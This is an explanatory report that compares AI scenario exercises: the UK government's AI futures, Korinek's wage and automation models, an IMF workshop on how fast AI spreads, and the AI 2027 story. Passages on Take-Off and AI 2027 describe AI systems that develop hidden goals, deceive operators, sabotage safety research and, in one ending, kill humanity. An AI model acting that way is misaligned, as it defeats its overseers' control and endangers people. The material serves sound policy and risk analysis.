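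In Transformation Economy, two American companies control nearly all the market. AI costs much less than the workers it replaces, and from 2029 most firms automate many jobs that people can do remotely. Only half of the replaced workers find new jobs, many with lower pay and less security. Entry-level hiring collapses in many sectors. AI is mostly safe and raises productivity, but unemployed people spend less, which cancels nearly all the expected growth. Britain collects less income tax and spends more on welfare, while much of the profit goes abroad.

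Some of Britain's advisers worry about a similar dependence. In October 2026 the Council for Science and Technology warned that Britain could become a "high-value AI customer" with little say over the technology, according to the Cyprus Mail's *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty* (2026). The council urged the government to invest in skills, data and computing, and to explore a publicly governed British model.

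The two scenarios differ in several ways at once, including how concentrated the market is, how much computing power firms can get and how well countries cooperate, so comparing them can't show what protects jobs. A labour ministry can use them to test a retraining plan. To learn whether more competition between AI companies would save jobs, it would need two scenarios that differed only in the level of competition.

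### Take-Off

In the Take-Off scenario, AI automates AI research, and from 2029 the best systems outperform experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. A partnership between the American government and leading companies controls them. Britain and other close allies get limited access several months later, and the public some months after that. China is close behind, and the race is as tense as the Cold War. The most advanced system has developed hidden goals during training. It resists human control and deceives its operators, who have already put it in charge of critical systems.

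Unemployment rises above recession levels, and again only half of the workers replaced find new work. But this time the economy grows as fast as it did after the Second World War, because wealthy people spend heavily on luxuries and companies invest heavily in AI. Whether mass displacement leads to weak or rapid growth therefore depends largely on who receives the profits and whether they spend them. The office says that the effects of automation on productivity and growth are uncertain and that more modelling is under way.

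Take-Off replaced Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, in which a company launches something like AGI that passes every safety check. Evaluators can't tell whether the system is safe or has recognised that they are testing it. The older scenario is harder in this respect, because readers of Take-Off know that the system is dangerous. Real officials would be more likely to face the uncertainty in the older scenario.

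### Benefits and existential harms

The benefits described in the 2026 edition include faster growth, easier access to public services and scientific breakthroughs in health and energy. Patients could receive more personal care, and people without training could get expert help with coding, design or legal drafting. The Government Office for Science expects AI to become the main source of Britain's continued productivity growth. In Augmented Growth, the economy could expand by as much as a third during the 2030s.

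The harms include cyberattacks, misuse of scientific knowledge, loss of human control and dependence on AI. Some appear even in the more favourable scenarios. In Slow Burn, many young people rely on AI companions and become less willing to form human relationships. In Augmented Growth, workers lose skills and struggle when AI systems fail.

The office's strongest warning is that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". In 2023 it had reported that many experts considered existential risks very unlikely, with few plausible ways for them to happen. Among the new scenarios, Take-Off gives the clearest account of how such harms could happen. After 2030, its AI systems might attack infrastructure or misuse science to gain power. The office doesn't estimate how likely this is, and because it left British policy out of all the scenarios, they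 don't show which government action would prevent it.

More recent official warnings make Take-Off harder to dismiss. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham cited a letter in which the AI Security Institute said AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute stressed that it was highly uncertain, but it thought AI improving itself without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. It also saw no reliable evidence that current safety methods would work for much more capable systems. These warnings do not show that any AI system has the hidden goals described in Take-Off.

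### Checking the METR figure

To show how fast AI has improved, the Government Office for Science cites METR's 50% time horizon, which it says rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The 12-hour figure matches the one for Claude Opus 4.6, but the March 2024 date is doubtful. METR's January 2026 table gives about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. If the office meant GPT-4, its date is a year late. The date could still be right if the best models barely improved on GPT-4 over the following year.

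That year makes a considerable difference to the doubling time. Going from 4 minutes to 12 hours takes about 7.5 doublings, or one every three months from March 2024 and one every 4.7 months from March 2023. Elsewhere in the same document, the office gives a doubling time of about seven months. At that rate, a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2024 would have reached only about 40 minutes by February 2026. A department that borrows these numbers for its own plans should check METR's data first.

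The scenarios don't depend on this calculation, because the office also used other evidence and expert judgment. But they are fairly cautious about software compared with METR's trends. Even on METR's slowest fit, AI can complete software tasks that take a person a working month with 50% success by February 2028. If 80% horizons stay about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, the same fit reaches a working month at 80% success around May 2029, close to when AI reaches that level in Transformation Economy. Officials who find METR's faster fits more convincing should consider that the same disruption could arrive a year or more earlier.

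### Leaving out the British government

Neither edition includes any new British policy, an approach the Government Office for Science calls "policy off". This lets officials add a proposed tax, training programme or safety rule to each future and ask what would change. If the scenarios already contained a government response, officials would first have to separate its effects from those of AI.

The scenarios are less realistic because they assume the British government would do nothing before 2030, which the office itself considers implausible. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches recession levels and AI becomes the decisive political issue, but the government gives workers no new help. A real government would almost certainly respond, perhaps badly, and its response would affect spending, hiring and public support for AI. The scenario is therefore useful for showing how much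 pressure a government might face, but not for predicting what would happen next.

It is also hard to exclude one government's actions consistently. In Augmented Growth, the most favourable scenario, the countries that set common safety standards include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain. Britain would presumably have helped negotiate those standards and agreed to apply them, so the scenario seems to depend on some of the British action that the office meant to exclude.

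The first edition had no broadly favourable scenario, because most of the experts thought that reaching such a future would require government action. The office added the Augmented Growth scenario in 2026 to balance risks and opportunities. This makes the set more useful to departments that also want to plan for AI's benefits.

### Leaving out the odds

The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods either. It argues that nobody can remove this kind of uncertainty by collecting more data or calculating probabilities. Leaving out likelihoods also makes it easier for departments to use the same scenarios, since the Treasury and the health department don't first have to agree on how likely Take-Off is.

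However, the office says in its key findings that it expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI, which makes Open Frontier less likely. It also expects global competition to continue, and it doesn't expect universal support for safety standards. Augmented Growth needs far more cooperation than the other four scenarios, though not universal support. A reader could conclude that the office considers these two scenarios less likely than the rest.

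The lack of probabilities matters most for expensive choices. A reform to replace revenue from taxes on wages would be valuable in Transformation Economy and Take-Off but largely wasted in Slow Burn. The Treasury would need at least rough probabilities to decide whether to pay for it now.

### What 32 members of the public thought

For the first edition, the Government Office for Science and the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation hired the research company Thinks to find out how people felt about the scenarios. Thinks recruited 32 people with varied backgrounds and opinions in three places. Each attended one workshop in person and another online. They ranked the importance of safety, capability, widespread use and constraints on AI, discussed the five futures, and then ranked the four factors again.

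Participants agreed that safety mattered most. They preferred AI Disappoints because it avoided the main dangers and people kept their jobs. Many considered job losses inevitable and wanted the government to prevent mass redundancies and use taxes to help displaced workers retrain. Some also asked how an economy could grow if unemployed people had no money to spend, the problem that holds back growth in Transformation Economy three years later.

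The study was small and quick, so it is weak evidence of how common these views are in Britain. The office had also deliberately written challenging scenarios, which probably made the risks more prominent. But the moderators explained this to participants, who had already expressed more concern than excitement before reading the scenarios. Their preference for AI Disappoints is still useful to know, because officials may treat slow progress as a missed opportunity when some voters would welcome it. The 2026 edition has no new study of this kind.

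### How the health department used them

The Government Office for Science says that departments across government have used its scenarios and regularly ask for them. Thirteen departments and agencies joined the workshops for the new edition, but the office describes only one use of the scenarios in detail, at the Department of Health and Social Care.

The department adapted three scenarios: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It extended each further into the future and examined the effects on patients, staff, care services and equality. It also considered whether Britain would build its own AI or depend on foreign suppliers. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, researchers and people from the AI sector about whether the results were credible, and revised the scenarios in response. The account explains the process well but doesn't name a policy that the department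 changed because of it. Reviewers find the same gap in research on scenario planning generally.

The department treated advanced AI as a given because it considered how Britain would use AI to be the important question for health care. That saved time, but it also removed both scenarios with low or moderate adoption. In Slow Burn, public opposition discourages some uses of AI in health care, and in Open Frontier, cultural expectations do the same. A hospital programme that succeeds only if doctors and patients accept AI could pass all three of the department's tests and still fail.

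Adding back the two missing scenarios would solve only part of the problem, because AI is weak in both. In every British scenario with a capability score of 3 or more, adoption scores at least 4. The office generally assumes that better AI will be used more, although it accepts that laws, habits and poor organisation could keep adoption low. The department would have to write a sixth scenario to test its plans against excellent AI that hospitals are slow to adopt.

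## The IMF's exercise on how fast AI spreads through the economy

None of the British scenarios combines excellent AI with slow adoption. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined that combination at a workshop in December 2025, alongside a future in which equally capable AI spreads very quickly. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, helped organise the workshop. Two years earlier, he had urged policymakers to plan for several AI futures at once. He had also worked out the scenarios he used in a mathematical model of wages, which helps explain why the speed of adoption matters so much.

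### Korinek's three scenarios

*Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek, 2023), published in the IMF's magazine, describes three futures. In the first, business as usual, AI automates some office work and displaced workers move into new jobs that are, on average, more productive. In the second, AI gradually becomes able to do all human work over 20 years. In the third, this happens within five years. The two timelines come from computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's guess in May 2023 that AGI, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, might be 5 to 20 years away.

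Korinek gave each scenario a probability of more than 10%, though he was highly uncertain. In the earlier labour ministry example, that probability is enough to rule out doing nothing, but choosing between the pilot and the full programme would require a narrower range.

The scenarios differ on whether there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do. Since the Industrial Revolution, machines have taken over simpler tasks and people have moved on to more complex ones. This can continue indefinitely if human abilities have no upper limit, but if the brain is a computer with finite capacity, machines that keep improving will eventually match everything it can do. New kinds of jobs would not help then, because every new job combines abilities people already have, which machines would have too.

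Korinek presented the same scenarios to a United States Senate forum on 1 November 2023. In his written statement, *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future* (2023), he proposed a "seed UBI", a very small universal basic income that would grow automatically if AI began to replace most work. He opposed a large one for now because existing welfare programmes cost less and target help better. But a system that can pay everyone takes years to build and would also be useful in a recession or natural disaster. He also asked for a commission to test welfare and taxes against each scenario, and for government departments to produce a plan for the necessary reforms within 12 months.

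Other witnesses saw less reason to prepare for mass displacement. Strain (2023), an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, called fears of technological unemployment overblown. Atkinson (2023), in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, expected gradual change and modest disruption. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) raised a different concern in *Written Comments for US Senate AI Insight Workforce Forum*, arguing that developers were concentrating on automation and surveillance, and that governments could steer them towards tools that make workers more productive. If he is right, which scenario comes true depends partly on policy.

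### The race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy made up of many small tasks. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of one holds back the rest. At any moment, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and only people can do the others. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* the amount of capital, such as machines and computers, and *L* the amount of labour. Workers earn more than machines as long as

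K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

The left side is capital per worker, and the right side is the number of automated tasks for each task that still needs a person. When the left side is larger, labour is the bottleneck, and firms pay well for it. As automation advances, capital is spread over more tasks and workers over fewer. Once the left side is no longer larger, there are more workers than the remaining human tasks need, so some compete directly with machines, and wages fall to the return on a machine doing the same work.

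Capital accumulation can prevent this for a time, because more machines produce more of what human work complements. The table uses Korinek and Suh's equations and starting values. At the start, machines can do 61% of tasks, and output and wages are both set to 100.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output if capital doesn't grow | Wages if capital doesn't grow | Capital needed to keep wages at 100 |
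|---|---|---|---|
| 61% (start) | 100 | 100 | The starting amount |
| 70% | 119 | 83 | 1.2 times as much |
| 80% | 131 | 44 | 1.8 times as much |
| 90% | 131 | 36 | 3.5 times as much |
| 100% | 131 | 36 | No amount is enough |

If the share rises to 80% and capital stays the same, output grows by almost a third while wages fall by more than half. To keep wages level, capital would have to grow by about 75%, which takes about 19 years at 3% a year. The same amount of automation could therefore be harmless over two decades but very damaging over five years. When machines can do everything, saving more no longer helps, because no human tasks are left for the extra capital to complement.

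Korinek and Suh simulate four cases. In the business-as-usual case, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and output and wages both grow by roughly 2% a year. If full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth case, AI quickly automates a large share of work but leaves a long tail of tasks that only people do, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Wages also collapse in this case, but they start to recover around year nine, once enough capital has accumulated.

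A long tail of human tasks protects workers permanently only if automation is slow enough. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, long-run wage growth rises with the speed of automation until machines automate 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Beyond that speed, capital accumulation can't keep up with automation and wage growth declines. Above 18% a year, wages collapse even though some tasks always remain for people.

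The same parameters produce the model's most striking number, economic growth of 18% a year after full automation:

(0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.18

Here 0.50 is what a unit of capital produces in a year, 0.04 reflects people's impatience to consume, 0.10 is the rate at which capital wears out, and 2 measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption. If a unit of capital produced 0.30, growth would be 8% rather than 18%. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts the 18% with Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise American productivity by 0.71% over ten years. But Acemoglu's figure is a forecast, while Korinek calls his results an illustration of possibilities.

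If a tenth of output goes to owners of resources in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages peak after about ten years even with gradual automation. Wages can recover after a collapse if AI speeds up invention, because workers and machines both become more productive. In the 20-year scenario, a government could keep wages growing by slowing automation, but output would eventually be a tiny fraction of what it could have been.

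The basic model leaves out delays in adoption, so firms can automate a task as soon as the technology allows, provided there is enough capital. If the five-year scenario had started when Korinek's article appeared, wages would have collapsed around the end of 2026. Yet in September 2026, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) described the effects on the labour market so far as relatively muted. AI may have progressed more slowly than that scenario assumed, or firms may be slow to use what it can do. The IMF workshop examined the second possibility.

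### The workshop of December 2025

The IMF held the workshop on 10 and 11 December with Korinek's research initiative at the University of Virginia. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), a note the IMF published in April, reports the results. On the first day, economists and AI specialists gave talks, including one from Google DeepMind. The second day was a closed scenario exercise. The main text gives attendance as around 50, while an appendix gives about 30 IMF staff and 15 outsiders. The outsiders came from organisations such as the Federal Reserve, RAND, Google DeepMind and several American universities. The list includes no trade union or developing-country government, although the exercise covered jobs and global inequality.

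Participants split into six groups. Each discussed one scenario and a few topics, first assuming that governments changed nothing and then considering how governments might respond. The first round resembled the British "policy off" approach, but the second let the groups start testing solutions straight away.

Both scenarios assume that AI reaches the level of human experts within five years and that, by the early 2030s, it can do most cognitive and physical work with the help of robots. These dates come from the heads of leading AI companies, and Barhoumi and colleagues acknowledge that the dates are much earlier than the median economic forecast implies. The organisers chose them to prepare for events outside the normal range, which is reasonable for a stress test but is not evidence that the companies are right.

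The only numerical assumptions in the appendix are dates. For example, data centre construction continues through 2026, and on the slower path investors lose confidence in 2027. The appendix gives no figures for growth, unemployment, tax revenue or debt, so the results indicate which way each might move but not how far. A finance ministry would have to add its own numbers before using the results in a budget.

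### Uneven adoption and runaway adoption

In the slower path, called baseline diffusion, many countries restrict AI and protect existing jobs. Licensing rules and the cost of human supervision hold back its use in services, and safety standards limit robots. Workers who feel threatened grow more hostile to AI. The name is unfortunate, because "baseline" suggests the most likely outcome, and Barhoumi and colleagues say that policymakers can't assume any single baseline.

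In the runaway diffusion scenario, AI faces little regulation and AI agents help spread the technology. Some firms operate with few or no employees, and robots build more robots. People are still paid to work in many industries, but employers increasingly see them as optional. A few large companies dominate AI.

| Effect | Baseline diffusion | Runaway diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Smaller gains, with wide gaps between industries | Larger gains in productivity and investment |
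| Jobs | Older workers keep protected jobs, younger workers are more exposed, and some people stop looking for work | Broad displacement in both office and physical work |
| Tax revenue | Gradual pressure | A sharper loss of revenue from wages, especially in countries that buy their AI from abroad |
| Social insurance | Growing strain, but existing systems broadly cope | Benefits tied to employment work less well, and spending needs could rise sharply |
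| Government debt | Persistent pressure on public finances | Greater pressure, with less room for new spending |
| Financial stability | AI firms that financed data centres with debt or shares run into trouble in 2027 | Job losses cause loan defaults, and AI-driven trading may amplify bubbles |
| Inequality between countries | Poorer countries remain less prepared, and local rules affect where investment goes | Investment and factories move faster to the best-prepared countries |

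The effects on jobs also depend on which tasks AI takes over. Barhoumi and colleagues cite research by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson on the difference between expert and routine tasks. Satellite navigation replaced the expert part of taxi driving, knowing the streets. More people could then do the job, so employment grew but wages stagnated or fell. Proofreading software removes a simpler task and leaves more demanding work, so fewer people are employed but those who remain earn more. Counting the jobs "exposed" to AI would not show this difference.

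In the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, labour's share of American income drops from 60% to 45% by 2030, but the economy is also 32% larger than it would have been without AI. Total labour income is therefore almost unchanged, and a flat tax on wages would raise about as much money, although much less relative to the size of the economy. Income from capital would be 81% higher. A country that could tax some of that increase might be able to afford generous support for displaced workers, but a country that mainly imported AI could have displaced workers and no AI profits to tax.

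Government debt could become a problem before AI speeds up growth. If investors expect AI to make people much richer, or to create a serious risk of catastrophe, they may demand higher interest rates now. Suppose a government owes as much as its economy produces in a year, and pays an interest rate two percentage points above economic growth. Even if its budget is balanced before interest, the ratio of its debt to output rises by about two percentage points a year. Faster growth could later reverse this, but a heavily indebted country might have to cut spending first, just as displaced workers needed help. Barhoumi and colleagues find little sign in current interest rates that investors expect extremely fast growth soon.

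Many poorer countries have grown by attracting factory investment with cheap labour, which matters less if robots make production cheap in rich countries. Their workers may also find it harder to earn money abroad, because demand for migrants falls. On the slower path, some displaced workers could instead move to countries that have not yet automated their kind of work.

### Which recommendations hold in both futures

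Barhoumi and colleagues divide their recommendations into four areas.

- **Taxes and welfare.** Governments should rely less on taxing wages, tax individuals' capital income more effectively and avoid crude "robot taxes". Welfare should reach people whether or not they have been employed.
- **Monetary policy.** Central banks should make more use of scenarios, because AI could push prices up or down and make unemployment a poorer guide to the state of the economy.
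- **Financial stability.** Regulators should collect data on how much banks and other lenders depend on AI firms, limit excessive borrowing and make sure lenders can absorb losses.
- **Competition and cooperation.** Governments should oversee dominant AI providers, develop public AI services, help workers learn new skills and cooperate internationally on taxes and standards.

The tax advice is explicitly meant for both paths, as is the advice to oversee AI providers and give small firms access to shared infrastructure or public AI models. Better data on adoption and on banks' exposure would also help on either path, and governments need the adoption data to tell which path they are on. Measures mainly for the runaway path include broad income support, possibly a universal basic income, and new monetary tools in case the usual ones stop working well.

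A payment system that can expand quickly is a robust policy because it is modestly useful if few people lose their jobs and essential if many do. Korinek made this argument for a seed UBI. Retraining is less dependable. Some participants warned that the occupations workers retrain for may also be shrinking, a problem that would be worse on the runaway path.

Helping small firms adopt AI is harder to justify as a policy for both futures. It could spread the gains beyond large companies on the slower path, but on the runaway path it could speed up displacement when workers already have too little time to adjust. The authors recommend helping workers move to new jobs, with measures such as retraining and wage insurance, instead of trying to slow adoption. But Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation can raise wages substantially, though with growing losses in output. Whether that trade-off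 is worthwhile depends on how well a government can redistribute income, so the best policy may differ between countries even on the same path.

Some policies are hard to test with these paths because the paths already assume different policies. Baseline diffusion, the slower path, includes restrictive regulation and strong job protection, while runaway diffusion has very little regulation. A ministry could not test a new job-protection law just by adding it to both paths and comparing the results, because baseline diffusion already includes similar laws.

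### The views are not official IMF policy

The note carries a disclaimer that its views are those of its authors and not necessarily those of the IMF, its Executive Board or its management. The web edition of Korinek's article, *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*, carries a similar one. The workshop assumed for the sake of discussion that robots would do most work by the early 2030s, and the IMF has not endorsed that assumption, so it would be wrong to report it as what the IMF expects.

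The workshop's rules also prohibited attributing comments to individuals, so readers can't tell whether most participants supported an idea or only one group did, or whether it came from someone with a commercial interest. Korinek had joined an economic council at Anthropic before the workshop, without pay, according to UVA Darden (2025), his business school. Anthropic later hired him for its research institute, which published his 2026 scenarios. These links are a reason to check the assumptions, but they don't show that the conclusions are wrong.

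### Adding a future in which AI progresses slowly

Neither IMF path includes a stall in AI's capabilities. AI keeps improving even after the investor disappointment of 2027. The exercise also dropped the business-as-usual scenario, to which Korinek had given a probability above 10% two years earlier. A policy that works on both paths is therefore robust only to different speeds of adoption. Public investment in power and data centres, for example, might make sense on both paths but be wasteful if AI stopped improving.

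Experts still disagree widely about AI's economic effects, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Its survey, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, covered 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public. Although respondents could choose a slow-progress scenario, all four groups expected substantial advances by 2030 (Wladawsky-Berger 2026). That supports giving fast progress a prominent place in the exercise, but not leaving out slow progress, especially when the dates come from people who run AI companies.

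The 2026 scenarios of Korinek and colleagues describe three possible futures for the American economy in 2030, including a slower case. They include numerical estimates for each future, but not its probability.

| | No AI | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks performed with AI | None | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Output compared with no AI | – | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
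| Unemployment rate | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the modest case, existing unemployment insurance would need little change. In the extreme case, almost one in five office and professional workers is unemployed, but wages in other occupations are 34% higher than without AI because the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics. Manual workers could do much worse under runaway diffusion, which includes robots in construction, mining and manufacturing.

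This model also allows a rough estimate for the future missing from the British set. The share of tasks performed with AI is the share AI can do multiplied by the fraction of those for which people use it. In the extreme scenario, AI can do 50% of tasks and people use it for 60% of those, so 30% of all tasks are performed with AI. If AI were just as capable but people used it for only 20% of the tasks it can do, as in the modest scenario, the share would be 10%. The direct boost to productivity would be a third of that in the extreme scenario, but still about one and a half times that in the substantial scenario. Slow adoption would give governments more time to prepare, but they would still have to plan for more change than in the modest scenario.

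## AI 2027, a single detailed story

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). It tells one story in great detail, whereas Korinek and his colleagues presented several futures for the American economy. The story follows an invented company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI takes over the work of improving AI. It then splits into two endings, one in which nearly everyone dies and one in which a small group of executives and officials gains enormous power. Millions of people have read it, including the American vice president, JD Vance, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

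### The authors

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, is known for an earlier forecast. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, he described a future in which AI models reasoned in written steps, training runs cost $100 million and the United States restricted exports of AI chips. All of this happened. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* also lists some misses, such as a predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen. The earlier forecast's success is a reason to read AI 2027, but it is weak evidence that AI 2027 is right, because many people made predictions in 2021 and few remember the ones that failed.

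OpenAI hired Kokotajlo the following year. He left in 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He also refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he believed he would lose his shares as a result. His picture of how such a company works deserves to be taken seriously because he worked at one, but the way he left is a reason to check it against other accounts.

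His co-authors include Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; and Romeo Dean, then a computer science student at Harvard. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

### From coding agents to automated research

In the story, AI agents in 2025 can order food and edit code but often do it badly. OpenBrain concentrates on agents that help with AI research, since faster research would keep it ahead of American and Chinese rivals. AI 2027 expresses the speedup as a multiplier. At 1.5, the company improves its algorithms as much in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it.

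| Date in the story | AI system | Multiplier | What the AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Well-specified coding, under careful management |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Build and run experiments almost as well as top experts |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | All coding, faster and more cheaply than the best engineers |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 | Most research, with people giving high-level direction |
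| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | AI research, better than any human |

In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Research goes only four times as fast, because experiments still need chips and extra programmers eventually have little useful to do. The multiplier applies only to algorithms, which AI 2027 credits with about half of AI progress. Computing power keeps growing at its old rate, so June's tenfold speedup in algorithmic research makes overall AI progress only about five times faster.

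OpenBrain then loses control of Agent-4, which it trains mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and only partly to be honest. Where nobody can check an answer, the training rewards one that merely looks honest. Agent-4 ends up with goals its developers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. It also does much of its thinking in a form people can't read. By September 2027 it is quietly sabotaging safety research and planning a successor that will serve its own goals.

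The company's researchers find warning signs but no proof. China stole Agent-2 in February and is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower tells the press, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

### Two endings

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which wins officials' trust and is transforming the economy by mid-2028. American and Chinese AI systems persuade both governments to fill special economic zones with robot factories and weapons, and then negotiate a peace that serves the AIs. In 2030, the system created by this deal kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

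In the slowdown ending, the same vote goes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts Agent-4's copies off from their shared memory and brings in outside experts, who catch the copies telling contradictory lies. The company shuts Agent-4 down and returns to AI whose reasoning people can read, giving up its lead over China. Meanwhile, the president transfers most of the computing power of five rival companies to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. By April 2028, OpenBrain has built superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task. According to Astral Codex Ten, even if this AI does what it is told, power would by default pass to at most a few dozen executives and officials.

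Jobs play a surprisingly small part in AI 2027. Junior software engineers struggle to find work in late 2026, and hiring of programmers nearly stops in July 2027, when OpenBrain first sells a cheap version of Agent-3. In October 2027, the month the committee votes, AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, but unemployment has risen by only 1% in a year and is still within its historic range. The dangerous systems are inside one company, and the spread of AI through the economy hardly affects them, so a labour ministry that watched only the unemployment rate would see little cause for alarm.

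### What rests on trends, war games and judgement

Up to the end of 2026, AI 2027 relies heavily on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. To forecast a superhuman coder in March 2027, it extends the trend in METR's time horizon and adds estimates of the gap between METR's tests and real work. For each later milestone, it combines a guess about how long human researchers would need to reach it with a guess about how much AI would shorten that time. AI 2027 estimates that the changes it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen about five times faster or slower, so a year of the story could take ten weeks or five years.

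The authors also ran about 25 tabletop exercises in which each participant pursued the goals of an assigned role. The exercises gave them a clearer idea of how companies and governments might react to one another, which extrapolating trends cannot provide. But the exercises are weak evidence of what a real president would do, because the players did not face a president's pressures. More than 100 people also commented on drafts.

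Agent-4's goals are a matter of judgement, and AI 2027 says experts have reached no consensus on what goals early AGI would have. It also says the story would be much more optimistic if AI still reasoned in readable English when it took over research. It compares predicting events after October 2027 to predicting the moves of a far better chess player. The slowdown ending was written afterwards, by asking what would most likely leave people in control, and AI 2027 recommends neither ending. The evidence is therefore best for 2025 and 2026, years before the extinction in 2030.

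### Why readers took 2027 for a forecast

The year in AI 2027's title was its authors' mode, the single most likely year for AGI to arrive. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, were later. Many readers understandably concluded that the authors expected AGI in 2027, because every chapter also has a date and they introduce the scenario as their best guess, with "predictive accuracy" as their goal.

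The most likely year in a forecast, its mode, can be years earlier than its median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, even though AGI has an 82% chance of not arriving that year. The median is the end of 2029.

Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when the work began, but it had moved to 2028 by publication. The team kept the original year because it was still the one he considered most likely and because, according to Astral Codex Ten, "it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested thinking of the story as faster than about 80% of possible outcomes. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and that a specific hypothesis can be valuable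 even if it is unlikely.

Writing AI 2027 one period at a time may also have made its timeline too fast. Each period describes what seemed most likely to follow the previous one. The most likely version of each step may involve no serious delay, but a long series of steps rarely goes smoothly throughout.

In November 2025 the authors added a paragraph about the mode to the foreword. Newspapers still reported in January 2026 that Kokotajlo had postponed the end of humanity. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) replied that the authors had never been confident about 2027, and that several articles had made the change look larger than it was by comparing their old mode with a new median. It also accepted that they hadn't published their old medians or their new mode very prominently. The table gives their medians for AGI, here meaning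 AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of estimate | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Over nine months, Kokotajlo's median date still moved later by about two and a half years, and Lifland's by three and a half. The newspapers were right that the dates had moved later but misstated the size of the change.

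### Faults in the timeline model

In mid-2025 a blogger known as titotal published a detailed critique of the model behind the March 2027 date. A central issue was the assumption that the time horizon might grow faster than exponentially. The story depends on this assumption. By March 2027, its AI can complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person years. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow about 54-fold in the 23 months after publication. To reach two working years, or about 4,000 hours, the horizon at 80% reliability would have had to be about 74 hours in April 2025. GPT-5, released four months later, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% reliability.

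Suppose the length of tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially, with the first doubling taking four months and each later one taking 10% less time. That length becomes infinite after 40 months whether AI starts with one-minute or one-hour tasks, so the best available measurement of present ability barely affects the forecast date.

In reply, the authors agreed that a graph they had publicised did not show a typical result of their model. They withdrew one argument for faster-than-exponential growth, which was based on the difference between companies' public and internal models. They also accepted that they could plausibly leave out RE-Bench, because their forecast for it did not fit their time-horizon trend, but they defended guessing the highest possible RE-Bench score as better than fitting no curve. In July 2025 they revised the forecast, moving its median back by a year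 and a half, and in December they replaced the graph.

These concessions weaken the case for March 2027 in particular, but they don't refute the idea that AI could speed up AI research, which doesn't depend on the shape of one curve.

### Grading the first year

AI 2027 contains so many figures that it can be checked against events more thoroughly than the British and IMF scenarios. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a self-assessment published in February, scores each quantitative prediction by how fast reality moved compared with the story. A score of 1 means that reality kept up, and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. The overall result was about 0.65.

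| Measure | In AI 2027 | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 (starting from 72%) | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date by which the leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

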